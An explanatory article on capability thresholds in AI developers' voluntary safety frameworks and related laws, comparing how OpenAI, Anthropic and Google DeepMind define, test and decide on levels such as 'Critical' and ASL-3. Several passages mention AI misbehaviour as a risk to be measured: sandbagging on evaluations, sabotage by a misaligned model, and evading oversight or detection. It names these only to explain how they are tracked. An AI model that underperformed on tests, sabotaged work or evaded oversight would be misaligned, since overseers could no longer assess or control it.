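# Capability thresholds in voluntary AI safety frameworks and the obligations they create

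## What capability thresholds are and where the terms come from

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model's developer has promised to take stronger precautions. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) describe these levels in safety frameworks, which are public documents that explain how they will assess and manage severe risks. The levels have names such as "High", "Critical" or "ASL-3". Most of them concern abilities that could help someone attack computer systems or make a chemical or biological weapon, or that could let a model act outside its developer's control.

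Readers outside the field usually first see these terms in a company announcement. In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that its new model Astra was its first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and that such a model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". This requirement comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote, applies and amends itself, and not from a law. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). What the announcement obliged anyone to do depends on what kind of promise a threshold is.

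### If-then commitments

The standard form of the promise attached to a threshold is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them.

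His worked example begins with what he calls a tripwire capability, which is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that this person has a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has no relevant expertise, but probably went to college and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The developer may offer a model with this capability only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model.

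People can sign up to this kind of commitment without agreeing on when the capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year expects the commitment to take effect then, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects the commitment to require little more than some testing. It is difficult to tell whether a model has the capability. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question, because novices would have to produce and release a real weapon, so developers mostly use much easier tests. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be near it.

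Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023. Its design followed work by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. Anthropic modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. It placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not reliable enough to add significantly to the risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. Before training such a model, Anthropic promised to make theft of the weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for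 states. It would deploy the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get help from it with causing a catastrophe. Anthropic also promised to pause if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to comply with these rules.

The biosafety analogy fails at the higher levels, because the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic left those ASLs undefined and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It likened this approach to "building the airplane while flying it".

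OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. It graded four categories of risk (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy) as low, medium, high or critical, and it graded each model before and after mitigations. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after mitigations was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower. "Critical" therefore originally meant that OpenAI had to stop developing the model, except for safety work, until mitigations lowered the score. OpenAI issued a second version in April 2025, so a "Critical" rating in 2026 does not necessarily carry the consequences set in 2023.

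Other companies use similar words for different things. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that Amazon calls its own "Critical Capability Thresholds". Both companies apply "critical" to every threshold they set, while OpenAI applies it only to its highest.

The term "if-then commitment" comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (October 2023), which presented such commitments as a stopgap until governments finished their regulations. Critics objected the same month. According to *Taking control* (2023), a responsible scaling policy presumes that frontier AI is safe until someone proves otherwise, lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, and includes no outside oversight or penalty if the company breaks its commitments.

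The two sides hardly differ on enforcement. Karnofsky grants in the Carnegie Endowment primer that voluntary commitments will not, in the long run, stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he defends them as prototypes for later regulation. The record so far partly supports each side. In February, Anthropic (2026) reviewed two and a half years of its policy and credited it with stronger safeguards at Anthropic, imitation by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some influence on laws in California, New York and the European Union, though this is the company's assessment of its own work. In the same post, Anthropic conceded that governments had acted slowly, and it recast part of its plans as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals.

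OpenAI has since asked for thresholds common to the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own pause in September as one reason for common standards.

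### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the same promises, set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

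Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how the company planned to keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model met or exceeded them. The companies' strongest promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds.

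The text sets no thresholds. Each company defines its own, with input from trusted actors and, "as appropriate", its home government. Thresholds may be based on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the context of use. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they left that assessment to themselves. A company that set its thresholds very high, or rated its safeguards highly, could therefore keep its promise as written without ever holding back a model. The companies may also change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly.

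*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places thresholds for "intolerable" risk in the tradition of the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition, however well anyone manages them. The word has a weaker meaning in the Seoul text, where a risk is intolerable only until the company mitigates it.

Governments made a separate and weaker promise. Twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds but had not yet defined them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the summit. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' pledge in FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* and added that it "will obviously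 have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Binding promises and soft law

A promise or rule is binding when someone outside the company can enforce it through a court or regulator. Soft law usually means written norms that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce directly. The Seoul commitments, which the companies themselves called voluntary, are an example. Companies do not always use "binding" to mean enforceable by outsiders. In 2023 Anthropic described its ASL-3 rules on security and testing as "difficult, binding constraints". It apparently meant that the rules would require effort, investment and planning, and it did not mean that anyone could sue to enforce them.

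The difference between hard and soft law is also a matter of degree. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, broke it down into obligation, precision and delegation, each of which can be stronger or weaker. Hard law imposes a legally binding duty in precise terms and gives a third party authority to interpret and apply it. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these dimensions. Abbott and Snidal were writing about international agreements, but their scheme also fits company frameworks fairly well.

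Obligation refers to whether a commitment is legally binding. The same act can be voluntary or required by law. For example, companies volunteered at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks, and California law now requires frontier developers to publish them.

A threshold is precise if its wording leaves little room for argument. Anthropic's 2023 definition of ASL-3 included a precise threshold for autonomy, which was a 50 percent success rate on a listed set of tasks. Its threshold for misuse was looser, requiring a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. Even a precise test can stop being informative. Anthropic reported that by 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high either. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity".

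Delegation concerns who interprets and applies the rule. In 2023, OpenAI gave the final decision to its chief executive or someone the chief executive named, advised by an internal safety group, and let its board reverse the decision. All of these people answered to OpenAI or governed it. The company also promised audits by independent third parties. This was a limited form of delegation, since an auditor could check the test results but could not halt a release.

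In Abbott and Snidal's notation, a capital letter marks a high level of a dimension, a small letter a moderate level and a dash a low one, so hard law is [O,P,D]. The Seoul commitments would rate about [–,p,–], and even the p is disputable. This softness is not necessarily a fault. Abbott and Snidal stress that actors often prefer softer forms, and in 2023 nobody knew enough about dangerous capabilities to write a good statute on them. The drawback is that an outsider who thinks a company has broken such a promise can do little beyond saying so in public, unless another law applies.

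### What a threshold term can do

A term may have effects even if it binds nobody. A word like "Critical" can describe a model, start a procedure inside the company, create a legal duty, or signal concern to outsiders, and people easily confuse these uses.

A description is a claim about what a model can do, but the same term can also refer to safeguards. Anthropic explained in 2023 that "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safety measures, as a biosafety level does, although it was convenient to call a model an "ASL-3 model" if its abilities merited those measures. In 2026 the company wrote that it had sometimes put safeguards in place as a precaution while unsure whether a model had passed the threshold. In such a case, a reader who learns that the safeguards are active knows how the company protects the model but can't infer what the model can do.

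The internal procedure can be quite detailed, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which left every step to the company itself. If a test gave a warning during training, Anthropic would check whether it had the containment measures for the next level ready. If so, it would make sure they were active and continue training. If not, it would pause training and examine whether the test had been too sensitive. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights.

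A legal duty arises only where a law or contract attaches one to the term or to the facts behind it. OpenAI (2026) keeps two documents for this reason. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond current law. "Critical" is a term from the Preparedness Framework, so readers need to check case by case whether a particular consequence of it is also a legal duty.

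A company may announce that a model might have critical capabilities before it knows whether the model has them. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a post of 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and that it was announcing this to be transparent with the public and security specialists. Anthropic had once hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence it could use to press other companies and governments to act. It reported in 2026 that this had mostly failed to happen, partly because its own doubts about whether a model had crossed made for "a weak external case". Outsiders have another reason to be cautious about such announcements, since a company's warning about what its product can do also advertises the product.

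One announcement may do several of these things at once. It helps to ask the questions in a fixed order because each answer limits the next. For example, a court can hardly enforce a step that the framework left to the company's discretion.

1. What does the term mean, in the version of the framework in force on that date?
2. Who decided that it applies to this model, on what evidence, and could anyone outside the company have decided otherwise?
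3. What does the framework then require, and does it contain an exit clause, wording that lets the company waive, soften or rewrite the requirement?
4. Can a court or a regulator enforce any part of it?
5. What did the company go on to do, and did any government or competitor act differently as a result?

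## How the terms are defined

Companies define a threshold term such as "Critical" in three layers. The harm definition specifies how much death or damage the company is trying to prevent. The capability description specifies what a model would have to be able to do before such harm becomes a serious prospect. The third layer is a set of tests that serve as proxies for the capability, since nobody can observe it directly. Each layer leaves some room for judgment, but the amount varies.

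### OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity

The wording OpenAI applied to Astra comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September used that definition almost word for word, although the company was already rewriting the framework.

OpenAI defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its two capability levels, High and Critical, both use this definition and differ in how the capability could lead to such harm. A High capability significantly increases the risk along an existing route, while a Critical one opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent".

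OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, which the company based partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, the harm must be severe, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The outcome must have been impossible with earlier tools (those of 2021, for example), and the damage must be immediate or impossible to repair.

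A model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without ...". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is that it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a high-level goal.

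The definition sets no number for "many", which refers to systems rather than flaws. In its account of Astra, OpenAI described expert assessments of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 high-severity flaws in the browser Firefox, and that it helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These flaws are also in one browser and one operating system, though OpenAI may well have tested others. The definition does not settle whether two very widely used systems would be enough.

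"Hardened" roughly means strengthened against attack, but OpenAI doesn't tie the term to a standard. The High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so the line between High and Critical depends partly on the word "reasonably". OpenAI lists military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure as examples of what attackers might hack. A browser is "critical" in a different sense, because so many people depend on it. "Novel" is also hard to apply, because competent security researchers could disagree about whether an attack that combines familiar techniques in a new order counts.

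The definition also became looser when OpenAI explained it to the public. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, telling reporters that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person's help at every third step would fit her description but would hardly be working "without human intervention". Her description also omits the requirement about all severity levels.

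The tests are more concrete, but none of them measures exactly what the definition describes. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but that benchmark tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, while the threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI also worried that a model might have seen the answers during training (contamination), so it built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed high-severity vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities). In the expert assessments, it broke out of the browser's sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer) and went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

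OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, describes how tests relate to thresholds. OpenAI sets in advance the levels of performance that may indicate that a model has crossed a threshold, and it calls what the tests measure "proxies". A high score is not conclusive, so people at the company must then weigh it with other evidence.

### Current wording at OpenAI and Anthropic

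Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes its thresholds as four abilities or uses that call for stronger precautions. The two that concern chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic previously arranged its thresholds as a series of ascending levels.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Words left to judgment |
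|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Help novices with basic technical training create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | "meaningful" assistance |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | "highly dangerous", "novel" |
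| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | "many", "hardened", "novel" |
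| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "highly performant" |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed | "superhuman", "several months" |
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "significantly", "serious potential" |
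| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon | "functionally substitute" |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, given wide access and some capacity for subterfuge | "moderate capacity", "plausible" |
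| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | "substantially attributable" |

The two most similar thresholds are OpenAI's High level for biology and Anthropic's CB-1. Both concern people with basic training and weapons that already exist in some form. Anthropic's is narrower because the model's help must extend to deploying the weapon, and the weapon must be capable of catastrophic damage. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching CB-1.

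At the next level up, Anthropic's definition is more quantitative than OpenAI's. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the model replaces specialists of whom there are perhaps only hundreds worldwide. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI compares its Critical biological threat with the most dangerous class of agents on the list of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A model can also meet OpenAI's threshold by running the whole production process itself through laboratory equipment, an alternative that Anthropic's definition lacks.

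None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so the OpenAI rating that made the most news in 2026 has no direct counterpart there. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for sabotage by a misaligned model. It lists a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a research category, which means OpenAI studies the risk but has not set High and Critical levels for it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for loss of control, with examples such as evading detection and hiding vulnerabilities in software, but OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

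### How much harm counts

The frameworks differ more in how they define harm than in how they describe capabilities, and the same phrase can refer to very different amounts of damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It gives no figure for the amount of damage, and it covers statutory definitions in separate documents.

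California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the bar far lower. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

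- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate also sets the threshold at more than fifty people. A lawyers' summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, confirms that the rest of the definition follows California's, including the single-incident requirement and the $1 billion figure.

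| Document | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure |
| AGORA, text of California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
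| New York State Senate, amended RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |

Suppose a model with no meaningful human supervision attacks a chemical plant's control systems, killing 200 people, seriously injuring nobody else and destroying $5 billion worth of property. A foreseeable and material risk of this event is a catastrophic risk under California law, since the deaths are four times the legal threshold of 50 people and the damage is five times the threshold of $1 billion. The event is still too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If "thousands" of people means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, the deaths are a tenth of OpenAI's threshold and the damage is a fortieth.

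California's definition probably doesn't cover every harm that OpenAI's does. If criminals directed a model through every stage of a cyberattack that cost $300 billion, the damage would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but it would probably fall outside California's, because the Californian clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight.

OpenAI uses both scales. Its Frontier Governance Framework starts at the legal figures and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Yet the Frontier Governance Framework's top cyber tier, Tier 3, repeats the "Critical" description nearly word for word. The same capability description is therefore used with two definitions of harm that differ by a factor of about 40 in deaths and 200 in money. Nobody can have calculated the description from the amount of harm, and a "Critical"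 rating should not be read as an estimate that thousands of people are likely to die.

The legal figures also changed during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53 started at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* shows that an earlier version also required the incident to involve "a dangerous capability", which the final definition omits. Before its amendment, New York's law used the term "critical harm" and started at 100 people, according to PYMNTS. Legislators in both states specified the size of the harm but not the capabilities that might cause it. SB 53 leaves each large developer to define its own capability thresholds.

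### Measuring a speed-up

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement looks more exact than its cyber level because it includes a rate. A model reaches it by being able to fully automate AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. One, the lagging indicator, is that the model causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so "sustainably for several months".

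If "several" means six, the model must sustain five times the 2024 pace for six months, or 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before it meets the condition. The total would be 15 months if "several" means three and 45 if it means nine. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster interval between generations, so six months (26 weeks) would contain six and a half generations, compared with 1.3 at the 2024 pace of 20 weeks each.

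"Sustainably" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the pace has already lasted several months or only that it could. On the second, more cautious reading, OpenAI could declare the threshold crossed after the first fast generation.

The leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", is meant to give earlier warning. A model that qualifies has reached "Critical" even if progress has not yet sped up. But OpenAI does not define "superhuman" in the threshold, so this indicator is vaguer than the other one.

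Anthropic set a lower multiple and explained it in more detail. One way to meet its threshold for automated research is to double the rate of AI progress, compared with both the rate the company would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

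Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, so it need not wait for the full period to pass. Its definition is looser about causes, requiring that it be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to more staff or computing power. An expanding company could dispute that at length.

### Broad or precise wording

The argument for broad wording is that both the threats and the tests change quickly. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, and made self-improvement its own category. If the company had defined "Critical" as a perfect score on ExploitBench, a model could have reached that level by remembering published answers. A model may also fail a test today and pass it next month with better tools, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing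 as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, OpenAI also proposed structured, evidence-based arguments about risk as a condition for continuing frontier training runs. It said that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

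Critics reply that a broad threshold can be read in very different ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, points out that the High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried to make a weapon with the model's help, one would succeed under the first reading and all 10,000 under the second. The critique also calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and objects to its emphasis on automation, since a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it automated their work.

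Another complaint is that OpenAI cut the framework's original four levels to two, which it did so that each level would correspond to specific commitments. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* acknowledges that the removed levels, Low and Medium, had little practical effect, because every decent model would by then be at least Medium. It still describes their removal as a loss, because a finer scale helped outsiders think about how models differed and how close each was to the next level.

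Changing threats are a good reason not to fix the tests, but they do not explain why "many" has no minimum or why "several months" could not be "six months". OpenAI could fix either number and still choose new tests every year. Anthropic's footnotes, with their "hundreds" of specialists and three model generations, show that a company can narrow a description without tying itself to a benchmark. One drawback is that a company that sets a minimum of five systems may feel entitled to ignore a model that breaks into four. Even so, an outsider trying to check a claim could dispute a stated minimum more easily than "many".

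On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company called it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. A perplexity score is exact, but it is less useful as a threshold because it does not show whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a power station. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

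## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Since the tests are only proxies, somebody has to decide whether the results mean a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI calls this decision a determination. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people inside the company make it, and outsiders mostly take part when the company asks them to.

### OpenAI's procedure

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. Finally, it covers changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, that make its last assessment out of date. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, settles doubtful cases. The procedure for a covered model has five steps.

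1. OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with its preset warning levels, which it calls indicative thresholds. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, and they give it the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would try to do the same.
2. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, add anything that affects how to read them, and send the report to the SAG.
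3. The SAG finds that the model has crossed the threshold, finds that it has not, or asks for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include laboratory studies, attempts by experts to misuse the model, or assessments by outside evaluators.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. This includes whether to release the model and whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.
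5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse them.

The third step leaves the most room for judgment. OpenAI says that a determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, but does not say how probable the capability has to be. A high score is not conclusive, but the SAG may conclude that a model below the indicative thresholds lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. The procedure therefore relies heavily on the automated tests to detect the capability. They could miss it if a model deliberately does worse than it is able to (sandbagging), in which case OpenAI's researchers are supposed to find a test method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

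OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has little independence from the executives it advises. The executives appoint its members to one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. They can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The framework does not require the board to review every determination.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

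Under its current policy, Anthropic reports its determinations mainly in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports cover all of its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described. For each threat, Anthropic discusses whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold. It publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

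Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

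Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each of the company's Critical Capability Levels, to catch a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the level itself and draws up a response plan. If the company judges that the model is still far from the level and that the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense when the threshold was too sensitive, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company made a particular change for that reason or for its own convenience.

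Google DeepMind lets "the appropriate governance function" decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, without saying which office or committee that is. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of that version of the framework, calls its governance section "thin". The criticism is fair, since the section is one paragraph long and names nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic do identify the people an outsider could hold responsible for a bad decision.

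The three companies also give outsiders different roles.

| What outsiders may do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | If OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted and evaluators are available | "As appropriate" | Where Google DeepMind considers it appropriate |
| Review the company's reasoning | If the SAG asks for an expert opinion | Required in one case, or if the Trust requests it | "As needed" |
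| Check that the company followed its procedure | No general provision | About once a year | No provision for outsiders; the company reviews itself at least yearly |
| Make the determination | No | No | No |

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its threshold for automated research, and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The first condition weakens the check considerably, because if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it does not have to obtain the review that might have caught the error.

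The Trust can fill this gap because in April 2026 Anthropic gave it the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. They see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must keep confidential information private but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

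### Finding a capability and failing to rule it out

A company can treat a capability threshold as crossed either because the evidence shows that the model has the capability or because the evidence does not rule it out. The second standard is much easier to meet, especially when the tests are poor.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company thinks before testing that there is a 30 percent chance its new model has a certain dangerous capability. Its test flags 90 percent of the models that have the capability, but also 20 percent of those that lack it. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability, and the test would miss 30 of them. The other 700 would lack it, and the test would correctly pass 560. So 30 of the 590 models that pass, or about 5 percent, would have the dangerous capability.

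If the company's model passes the test, there is still a 5 percent chance that it has the capability. A company that applies the label only when the capability is more likely than not would withhold it, but one that applies the label whenever the chance is 1 percent or more would apply it to the same model with the same test result.

A positive result would raise the chance to about 66 percent (270 out of 410), so both companies would apply the label. The stricter company would apply it even after a negative result, so this test cannot change its decision. To clear the model with one negative result, that company would need a test that caught a little over 98 percent of capable models with the same rate of false alarms. A second negative result from an equally good test would also be enough, reducing the chance to about 0.7 percent, but only if the two tests made their mistakes independently.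 Two written tests of biological knowledge would probably miss many of the same models.

The estimate before testing also matters. If the company had started from 5 percent instead of 30, a single negative result would have left a chance of about 0.7 percent and satisfied the stricter rule. This starting estimate should rise as models become generally more capable, so the same negative result may be enough to clear last year's model but not this year's.

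None of the three frameworks sets a percentage, but each company has used some form of the weaker standard. Google DeepMind wrote it into the definition of one of its Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for significant but less than severe risks. A model reaches this level when it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Anthropic's current threshold for sabotage similarly requires only that a catastrophic act of sabotage be plausible.

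OpenAI's framework contains no such rule for determinations, though it calls for staff to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI still used the weaker standard for Astra in August 2026, then gathered more evidence and found in September that the model met the Critical threshold.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In 2025, two companies applied higher levels to their models without establishing that the models had the corresponding capabilities. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High capability in biology.

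Anthropic's policy at the time required this kind of caution. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, put the burden of proof on the company. To keep a model under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, Anthropic had to show that it was sufficiently far below the thresholds for ASL-3. The case had four parts:

- It had to identify the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause harm.
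- Its tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
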